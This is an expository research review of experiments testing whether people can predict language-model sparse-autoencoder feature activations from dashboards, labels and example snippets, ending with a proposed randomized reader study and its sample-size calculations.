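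The highlighting probably makes the main task easier than predicting from plain text. If a feature responds to the names of months, the four genuine snippets have months highlighted, while the intruder might have "of" and "table" highlighted. The intruder's highlighting looks arbitrary even to someone who hasn't worked out the pattern. Someone predicting whether a new, unmarked text will activate the feature doesn't get that hint.

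It also matters that the judges were the researchers themselves, who know a lot about SAEs and saw the same features repeatedly. They shuffled the trials to limit what they could carry over from one to another. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, although each feature had only three to five trials. Outsiders can do this sort of task too. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people recruited through Prolific looked for the intruder among four highlighted examples of a concept or rated such examples, and 24 people did a forward simulation task.

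Language models are good stand-ins for people on this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the 56 features correlated at 0.84 with human accuracy. People mostly did better than the model, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

Comparing the snippets by overall similarity worked much less well. Paulo and Belrose tried a calculation much like the Machine Interpretability Score, but replaced DreamSim with a small model that turns text into vectors. The results had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy, compared with 0.80 for DreamSim on vision units. One reason is that a feature may depend on a single token, such as "although", and two very similar snippets about football may differ in whether they contain it. The researchers also suspect that their vector model was too small, so a larger one might close some of the gap. But a general sense of the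 examples' subject is probably less useful for text than for photographs.

### Predicting from a written label

Most dashboards also give the feature a short label, which a language model writes after reading the top examples. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with a task much like the choice between two photographs. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each one, they read the label and two texts, then chose the text they thought would activate the feature more. One text activated it strongly, while the other had a similar meaning but didn't activate it at all.

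| Source of the label | Correct out of 50 | Accuracy | Rescaled (guessing = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.00 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% | 0.27 |
| GPT | 37.33 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Claude | 40.67 | 81% | 0.63 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% | 0.75 |

Neuronpedia is a website with dashboards for many SAE features. Its default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The GPT and Claude labels also come from Neuronpedia, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently wrote them. The Activation Oracles method trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations.

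SAEExplainer also labels a feature without using its examples. It inserts the feature's direction into a language model, which then writes a label. To train this model, He and colleagues had it write several labels for a feature. Another model wrote short texts to fit each label, and the researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. The training then favoured labels whose texts activated the feature strongly over plausible labels whose texts didn't.

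With the default labels, people did only a little better than guessing. The standard error of a score of 62 percent on 50 features is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.07

if the three annotators tend to succeed and fail on the same features. Chance could therefore explain even the 12-point lead over guessing. The 25-point gap between the default labels and those of SAEExplainer is too large to dismiss in this way, but the 6-point gap between SAEExplainer and Claude is not.

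One of the paper's examples suggests that a label can go wrong by being too broad. A feature of the language model Gemma 2 9B has a default label about coding syntax and web development, while SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart and its core library. A text about HTML, written to fit the default label, didn't activate the feature. A text written to fit SAEExplainer's label activated it at 135.5, well above its highest recorded value of 80.6. The default label isn't false, since Dart code is a kind of coding syntax, but a reader who sees only that label has no reason to choose Dart over HTML.

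The annotators saw no examples, so their scores measure what the label conveys. Someone who also sees the snippets might notice that they are all in Dart, or might trust the label and not look closely. He and colleagues don't say whether an annotator could see the same two texts under several labels. If so, a good label could have helped the annotator answer correctly under a bad one, and the real differences between labels would be larger than the measured ones.

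This experiment, the odd-text task, and the labelling and rating studies below did not compare different ways of displaying a feature. The counterpart of comparing natural and synthetic images would be to randomly assign people to different dashboards and measure how well they predict activations.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

People can see an obvious pattern in a unit's top examples and still learn little about the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* when they looked at the same neurons with different collections of text. The final layer of BERT, an earlier language model, summarizes a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, random Wikipedia text and novels.

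The sentences that most activate neuron 221 differ by dataset. Those from Quora are questions about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering dataset describe historical events and begin with a date, and those from the novels describe people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who saw only the Quora sentences would probably label it a song-title neuron.

To see how common this is, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several sentences shared. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Two people judged each set.

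| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both judges found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The result for random directions, in the second row, is the most troubling. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, so nobody would expect it to represent anything, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as those of a neuron. In BERT, then, a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is no evidence that the model uses the unit to represent that pattern.

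The neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would show 1. The paper gives 25 as the number of neurons, but its counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so this seems to be the number of sets. The average probably comes from considerably fewer neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion with geometry. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where sentences with similar content lie close together and each of the four collections forms its own cloud. The top examples for a direction are the points furthest along it, at the edge of the cloud. These points are often neighbours and so share a topic, but the topic differs from cloud to cloud. Consistent with this, the top sentences were more like close neighbours in the sets with a pattern than in the sets without one.

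Combining the collections wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. In 62 percent of comparisons between two collections, the top-ten activations didn't overlap. In those cases, a combined top ten would come entirely from one collection and leave out the pattern from the other.

The same few sentences also appear in the top-ten lists of many neurons. A Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song is on the lists of 56 of the 768 neurons. The most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences take up 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers left these sentences out, so they aren't its main cause.

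The judges may also have imagined some of the patterns. One judge found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

The neurons weren't meaningless, however. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of a neuron and a token showed a steady rise or fall. Chance alone would produce about

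2 / 5! = 1.7 percent

In all four collections at once, 1.9 percent of pairs did so, whereas chance would produce almost none. So some directions keep a meaning across very different texts, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find it.

It isn't clear how far the illusion extends to SAE features. The BERT study used whole sentences, and BERT's neurons have some positive or negative value for every sentence. A sparse feature is zero on most text, so if it responds only to song titles, a dataset without song titles should have no activating examples to mislead people. But SAE features can be active on several kinds of text, and a dashboard built from web pages might not show how a feature responds to computer code or legal contracts. Researchers could also use random directions in the same layer as a control, to check whether people find patterns in those examples just as often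 as they do for SAE features.

### Similar texts that fail to activate the feature

Someone who correctly identifies what the examples have in common may still predict wrongly, because a feature may activate on only some texts with that property. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, 10 from the top of its activation range and 5 from the rest, and asked it to write new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate it.

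Most features had high sensitivity. In the widest SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about a million features each, average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87, so roughly one new text in seven failed to activate the feature it was written for. In SAEs with 65,000 features, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94.

Some features did far worse than the averages. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6 percent) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (just under 2 percent) on a fifth or fewer. The test rates a feature by how well its description distinguishes texts that activate it from texts that don't, so a feature can rate highly even if it doesn't activate on many other texts that fit the description equally well.

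The language model might have written bad imitations, so the researchers had people check them. The annotators saw several activating snippets and one new text, and rated how closely the new text matched the snippets without knowing where it came from. At least one of the researchers helped annotate. All the features scored high for interpretability.

| New text | Number | Rated "indistinguishable" from the examples |
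|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% |
| A real activating text for this feature | 24 | 83% |

They also judged 16 texts written for other features and rated every one as unrelated or only weakly related. So they were paying attention and could tell a good match from a bad one. If they had used the same judgement to predict activations, they would have been wrong about most of the 62 texts.

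This was a rating task, and the researchers chose the 62 texts because the feature hadn't activated on them, so the result doesn't give people's overall error rate. It does show that some errors don't come from misreading the examples. There were only 24 real texts for comparison, so the margin of error on the 4-point difference is close to 20 points, and the imitations could be somewhat worse than they seem.

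Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so on a text about algebra it may activate only the algebra feature. The mathematics feature's top examples then show geometry and calculus, and the dashboard doesn't show that algebra is an exception. This could help explain why wider SAEs, which have room for more specific features, have lower sensitivity.

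Part of the measured failure may be an artefact of how little text comes before the token meant to activate the feature. About 30 percent of the new texts have five or fewer tokens before it, and these texts failed more often. Eight features scored well on interpretability but had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think the short lead-in may be the reason for three of them.

However, the study covers the easier features. The researchers excluded features that were rare or that often failed to activate on their own shortened examples, which removed nearly four fifths of the sampled features in the widest SAEs. The excluded features may depend on more context than a short snippet shows, which would make them hard for people reading short snippets too.

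### Rating features and their explanations

In many studies, people judge how clear a feature is without making any prediction. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons on examples from across their activation range, and found the features much easier to interpret. Google DeepMind's papers on two SAE designs, Gated and JumpReLU (2024), also used human ratings, and found the new designs about as interpretable as the ones they were compared with. Researchers can use such ratings to compare kinds of unit, but the ratings may not measure understanding, since people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they described vision features.

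Other studies had people write or judge explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in GPT-2. They also paid contractors to write and evaluate explanations for comparison. To score an explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token, then correlated the predictions with the real activations.

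OpenAI reports that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's and that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that people also preferred the explanations with higher scores, so the score reflects something readers value. But a model made the predictions behind the scores, so these results show how well people write and judge explanations, not how well they could predict a neuron's activations after reading one.

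A high score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. By this stricter test, even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. The research group EleutherAI found that language models and people wrote similar explanations of SAE features. The models may have caught up with people, features may be easier to describe than neurons, or people and models may make the same mistakes when they summarize the same top examples.

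According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the explanation fits them. The score is the share of those inputs that it fits. This rewards explanations that are too broad. For example, if the ten snippets that activate the Dart feature most are all in Dart, the explanation "computer code" fits every one and scores 100 percent. But if only one code snippet in fifty is in Dart, the same explanation wrongly predicts activation for the other 49.

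*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an alternative that covers a unit's whole range. The researchers tested it on vision models, but the same logic applies to text. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a concept and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. The researchers then estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The workers didn't need to know about the neuron or predict its activation, because their answers about where the concept appears served as the label's predictions.

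The main obstacle is that concepts are rare and workers make mistakes. In a trial run, about 13 percent of their answers were wrong. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a worker who checked them all would correctly mark about

0.87 × 50 ≈ 44

and wrongly mark about

0.13 × 49,950 ≈ 6,500

The researchers therefore chose mostly images that activated the neuron strongly and probably contained the concept, and corrected the estimate for this uneven choice. They also combined the answers of two workers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. If that estimate is 1 percent and both workers say yes, the probability that the concept is really there is only

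(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

These steps cut the cost of the full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks and five methods of explaining them. A later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), uses three workers and 180 images per neuron, up from two workers and 90 images, but its estimated correlations still have an expected error of 20 to 25 percent.

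The best method reached an average correlation of only 0.19, so its labels accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in activation. That method chooses a label to fit the neuron's whole range of activations. Two methods that rely on language models averaged 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these methods describe only the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific.

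The default labels used by He and colleagues seem to have had the opposite fault, at least for the Dart feature. Both faults can arise from reading only top examples, because a list of texts that activate a feature doesn't show which similar texts don't. The label writer has to guess whether the feature responds only to Dart or to any code. Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels based on top inputs to work better for SAE features than for neurons, because each feature should respond to fewer unrelated things.

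## What the vision experiments imply for language-model feature dashboards

A dashboard for a language-model feature usually shows more than top-activating texts and a label. Some of these additions address weaknesses that the image experiments exposed, but nobody has measured how much each one helps readers predict the feature's activation. For now, the image experiments are the best guide, to the extent that reading text snippets resembles looking at photographs.

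### The parts of a dashboard

Neuronpedia hosts more than 50 million features and other directions, and most of its features have a page in a format that Anthropic introduced. The site's guide, *SAE Features*, lists the parts of the page: the texts that activate the feature most, statistics, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, correlated neurons, an automatic label, and a box for testing new text.

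On Neuronpedia, one feature of the language model Gemma 2 27B has the label "testing". The tokens it promotes most are "testing", "Testing" and "tests", which fit the label. The tokens it suppresses most, such as "monger" and "fera", have no obvious connection to it. The page gives an activation density of 0.011 percent, based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. If the density is a share of tokens, the feature was active on about

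24,576 × 128 × 0.00011 ≈ 346 tokens

out of 3.1 million.

The language model that writes a feature's label is given much the same evidence as the reader. In one of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, it gets the token with the strongest activation, the 24 tokens around it and the top ten output tokens. Such a label can save time, but it adds no information about weaker activations. It can also be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature whose automatic label seemed partly inaccurate, because the feature's top texts showed verbs that take a body part as an argument.

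Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a dashboard for models that sort texts into categories. The model in their main example sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. For each article, the reader sees a few tokens around the one that activates the feature most, and can switch from the highest activations to a lower range, such as 1.58 to 2.02. A histogram shows how many articles fall at each level of activation, and a heatmap below it shows the model's average probability for each category at that level. The heatmap replaces the list of promoted tokens because this model outputs a category rather than the next word.

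### Real texts, and more than one

Borowski and colleagues included natural images only as a baseline, and concluded that new visualization methods should have to outperform them. The same standard is easy to apply to text because dashboards already show real texts. It assumes that readers want to predict activations on similar real text, which they usually do.

Text needs different alternatives to real examples, though, because gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different version of a word. A program can swap whole tokens to raise the activation, but the result is often unreadable. The realistic alternatives to real snippets are a written label, a list of promoted tokens, or examples that a language model writes. A new labelling method should therefore have to help readers more than the snippets alone do. The label experiment by He and colleagues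 had no group that saw only snippets, so it can't show whether even its best labels do this.

People also predicted better with nine images than with one. Several texts should help for the same reason, because readers can rule out explanations that fit only some of them, but the texts must differ in useful ways. In one SAEfarer example, five of the six top snippets contain "weapon" or "weapons", and four of those are about nuclear weapons. The fourth snippet about nuclear weapons adds very little to the third. A dashboard could replace near-duplicates with more varied examples.

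Extra texts also take longer to read than extra images take to view. Nine snippets of 32 tokens contain roughly 216 words, which take almost a minute to read at 240 words a minute. In the covering task of Zimmermann and colleagues, people looked at nine images, compared two more and answered in under ten seconds. Readers can skim using highlighted words, but they may then miss the context that distinguishes one use of a word from another. The best number of texts may therefore be smaller than the best number of images, or readers may need more time.

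### Contrasting examples

The contrasting images in the vision experiments came from the bottom of each unit's activation range. For a sparse feature, the bottom of the range is uninformative because the activation is exactly zero on nearly all text. For example, a random snippet about gardening that doesn't activate a nuclear weapons feature does little to explain that feature.

A more promising contrast is a near miss, an idea from Patrick Winston's 1970 work on machine learning. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) illustrates it with arches. Two pillars that touch each other under a roof are a near miss because they lack only the gap an arch needs, while a tower of blocks is a far miss. Carefully constructed near misses can considerably speed up a program's learning, but there are no general principles for constructing helpful ones.

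For the feature that responds to the programming language Dart, a snippet of HTML that does not activate it would be a near miss. It would rule out the explanation that the feature responds to computer code in general, which twelve more snippets of Dart could not do. A program could look for near misses by taking a snippet that activates the feature and searching for similar ones on which its activation is zero.

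The benefit of contrasts in the vision experiments is less certain to carry over, because part of it came from elimination, the shortcut that *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured. Readers would have to learn from near misses where the feature's pattern ends. A fair test therefore needs texts that don't activate the feature and are of kinds the display didn't show, so that readers can't rule them out by matching them to the examples.

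### Weaker activations and silence

Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel moved their query photographs from the extremes of activation to the 99th percentile. Many text features are barely active, if at all, at that percentile. The "testing" feature, for example, was active on about 346 tokens, and therefore in at most 1.4 percent of the 24,576 prompts, so its activation is zero at the 98th percentile of prompts.

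Applying the vision finding to text therefore means asking separately whether people can tell that a feature activates at all and whether they can recognize its weaker activations. The finding does seem to hold for weaker activations. Kerrigan and colleagues say that a feature's strongest activations commonly have a clear focus while the weaker ones are noisier. The feature with the nuclear weapons also activates weakly on troops in Afghanistan and on a planned military operation. Another feature's top snippets are all about the Space Shuttle, but it activates more weakly on Star Trek fans and on someone being "shuttled" somewhere. A reader who has seen only the top snippets would probably not predict these weaker activations.

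In the odd-text task of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, accuracy for the most interpretable features stayed above 75 percent even on weak activations. This result is partly circular because each feature's rating was its average accuracy over all activation levels, so a feature with low accuracy on weak activations could hardly have reached the top group.

Some dashboards already include snippets from lower activation bands, which may help readers understand weaker activations, but the image experiments did not test this. How much this would matter depends on what the weaker activations do. Kerrigan and colleagues describe them as noisier and less important. If they are less important, misunderstanding them matters less than the drop in accuracy suggests.

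Telling activity from silence is harder than a score from a balanced test suggests. Suppose a reader correctly recognizes 90 percent of the prompts that activate the "testing" feature and 90 percent of those that don't. If 1.4 percent of prompts activate it, the share of the reader's positive predictions that are right is

(0.9 × 0.014) / (0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 0.986) ≈ 0.11

So eight out of nine of these predictions would be false alarms. An experiment on text should report false alarms and misses separately, because their ratio in ordinary text is so different from their ratio in the test.

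### Predicting the effect of an edit

Replacing a word is the closest text equivalent to covering part of a photograph. In the covering task, people did only slightly better with reference images than without. Whether people would do equally badly with text depends on why they did badly with images.

If participants in the vision experiments struggled mainly because of the large square, dashboard readers should do better, because changing "nuclear" to "chemical" alters only one thing and leaves a natural sentence, which the square could not do. If participants struggled mainly to find a familiar pattern in a new example, dashboard readers will have the same trouble. The results with blurred reference images point towards this second explanation.

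Text also makes it easy to look for the cause in the wrong place. A language model processes each token together with the earlier ones, so a highlighted word may activate a feature only because of something several sentences back, much as with the "Despair" feature in the vision model. In Kerrigan and colleagues' pilot study, five PhD students explored SAEfarer and often asked to see the whole article. The researchers point out that a snippet copied into the test box may not produce the activations that the dashboard displays for it, because the rest of the article is missing. (Their news classifier is based on BERT, which also uses the tokens that come afterwards.)

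A reader could identify the highlighted words perfectly and still be bad at predicting how the feature's activation changes when someone edits the text preceding those words. The vision result is a reason to test predictions about such edits separately.

### Confidence and the test box

The weak link between confidence and understanding is likely to hold for language-model dashboards too, because it concerns how people judge a set of examples rather than how they see. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy when people used natural exemplars to choose between two photographs, but dashboard readers are closer to the people who had to describe a feature in their own words. The results for random directions in BERT showed that a clear theme in a set of texts can easily give readers false confidence.

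Users can rate a dashboard highly without understanding the features it shows. The five students gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, a score considered "good", but some found features they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own examples. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to check what they think a feature represents.

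A dashboard's test box could give users the kind of feedback that lay participants in the image experiments found helpful, if they write down a prediction before testing each text. The choice of texts matters, because a near miss can expose a mistake that ten more texts of the same kind would leave hidden. Barez and colleagues report growing demands for falsifiable claims about neural networks, and a label becomes one when someone uses it to predict a doubtful case.

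### What activates a feature and what it does

The image experiments tested whether people could predict what activates a unit. The promoted tokens on a dashboard instead show how a feature changes the model's output. Someone who can predict what activates a feature may be unable to predict its effect on the output.

The tokens a feature promotes can differ from what its label suggests. On Neuronpedia, a feature labeled "documentation links and related topics" promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" but suppresses "documentation". This makes sense if the feature helps the model predict the headings that follow such a link, but a reader who expected it to make the model write "documentation" would be wrong.

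*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that reliably track something in the input from features that reliably change the output, and finds that the same feature rarely does both. Researchers test a feature's effect on the output by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. One feature activates strongly on tokens such as "primary", but strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing the phrase "primary school".

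The effect can also change with the strength of the steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B whose top texts suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Moderate amplification replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. The result was cleaner for a feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B, where pushing the activations against the feature's direction made the model speak as a collective "we".

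The effect of suppressing a feature can depend on which other features are suppressed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time without damaging its recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the sentences kept their structure but placeholder text replaced their content. A dashboard for any one of the three features would not show this interaction.

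The vision experiments on prediction offer no reason to assume that what activates a feature matches its effect on the model's output, so a dashboard needs separate evidence for each. The two sometimes match, as they did for the pencil feature in LLaVA. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that combining input-based and output-based descriptions worked best for predicting both what activates a feature and what effects it has.

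### An experiment with readers

A randomized experiment could settle which displays help readers predict a feature's activation. Each reader would see only one kind of display:

| Group | Snippets for each feature |
|---|---|
| No display | None |
| Top texts | The 12 with the strongest activations |
| Whole range | 3 from each quarter of the activating texts, ranked by activation |
| Top texts and near misses | The 8 strongest and 4 similar texts that don't activate the feature |

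The three displays contain the same amount of text, so none has the advantage of offering more to read. They omit labels and promoted tokens because readers might rely on those and ignore the snippets. Researchers could later add groups who see these parts without repeating the rest of the experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues cite this as an advantage of showing each person only one condition.

For every feature, the reader would answer two questions. In the first, the reader sees a new text without highlighting and judges whether it activates the feature. Half the texts do, with equal numbers from each quarter of its activation range. The others don't, but they are similar in subject to texts that do, so recognizing the subject isn't enough. If the display shows Python and HTML as near misses for the Dart feature, the test text that doesn't activate it should be in another language, such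 as Java. Some texts should also come from a different collection than the snippets, since the meaning of a BERT neuron seemed to change between collections.

The second question shows an activating text, highlights the token where the activation peaks, and replaces one word. The reader says whether the activation falls by more than half. The edit changes the highlighted word in half the trials and an earlier word in the rest. For each kind of edit, the activation falls by that much in exactly half the trials, so a reader who assumes that only the highlighted word matters will be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers would have to run every edited text through the model with all its earlier context, and show readers that context too.

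The group without a display is essential, because readers might do fairly well on the edits by guessing that "missile" matters more than "the". The same rules for excluding careless participants should apply to all four groups. Expertise made no clear difference in the image experiments, but it may matter for text, since someone who has never seen Dart code can hardly tell it from Java. Researchers could ask participants about such knowledge beforehand or leave out features that require it.

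If the whole-range group did better than the top-texts group on weak activations, dashboards should show more of the range. If it did no better, the weaker activations may have no pattern that people can recognize. If seeing near misses helped readers identify texts that don't activate the feature, that would mean top texts leave the boundary of a pattern unclear. If every display helped readers predict activations on new texts but none helped them predict the effects of edits, the results would be much like those of the image experiments.

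### How many answers it would take

Suppose one display gives 60 percent accuracy and another gives 70. To detect this difference with 80 percent probability, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

independent trials. Here 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the two error rates.

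Trials by the same reader are not independent, because some readers are better than others. If each reader answers m trials and any two of those answers have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each reader completes 20 trials and the correlation between a reader's trials is 0.05, the number of trials needed per group increases by a factor of 1.95, from 356 to about 694. This requires 35 readers per group.

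The three comparisons of most interest are top texts against no display and each of the two other displays against top texts. Dividing the 5 percent risk of a false positive among them raises the number of trials needed in each group from 356 to 475. Multiplying by the same factor of 1.95 gives about 926 trials, which requires 47 readers in each group, or 188 in total. Each type of question needs this many trials, so every reader would judge 20 new texts and 20 edits.

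Features also differ, and showing the same ones to all groups removes much of that problem. What remains is that a display may help with some features more than with others. If its advantage varies by 15 percentage points from feature to feature, an experiment with 20 features has an extra standard error of

15 / √20 ≈ 3.4 points

The whole design allows for an error of only about 3.6 points, so this extra error would almost double the variance. Using 100 features would reduce the extra error to 1.5 points, and each reader could judge a random 20 of them.

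The pilot with 80 neurons in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* supports the same conclusion. The researchers used its data to simulate smaller experiments. When they kept all the answers for only 30 neurons, the average score varied by about 0.014 between simulations. When they kept all 80 neurons but only three answers about a single image for each, the average score varied twice as much.

Reading twelve snippets per feature takes a little over a minute, so 20 features would take about 24 minutes, plus the time for the questions. Asking for more detailed predictions would quickly become impractical. Chiaburu and colleagues had people rate the activation of every patch in ten images as low, medium or high for each of two vision features. With 16 patches per image, this required 320 ratings, and the whole experiment took participants 25 minutes on average.

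Simple predictions about text are easier. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a new way to train SAEs, three people each made 450 predictions about 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their answers matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini in 97.3 percent of cases. Such high agreement is easy to reach if most of the texts are plainly unrelated to the feature, which is another reason to include texts that don't activate the feature but resemble those that do.

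Detecting smaller effects would require a much larger experiment. Distinguishing 65 percent from 70 percent takes 1,377 independent trials per group, almost four times as many as distinguishing 60 percent from 70 percent.
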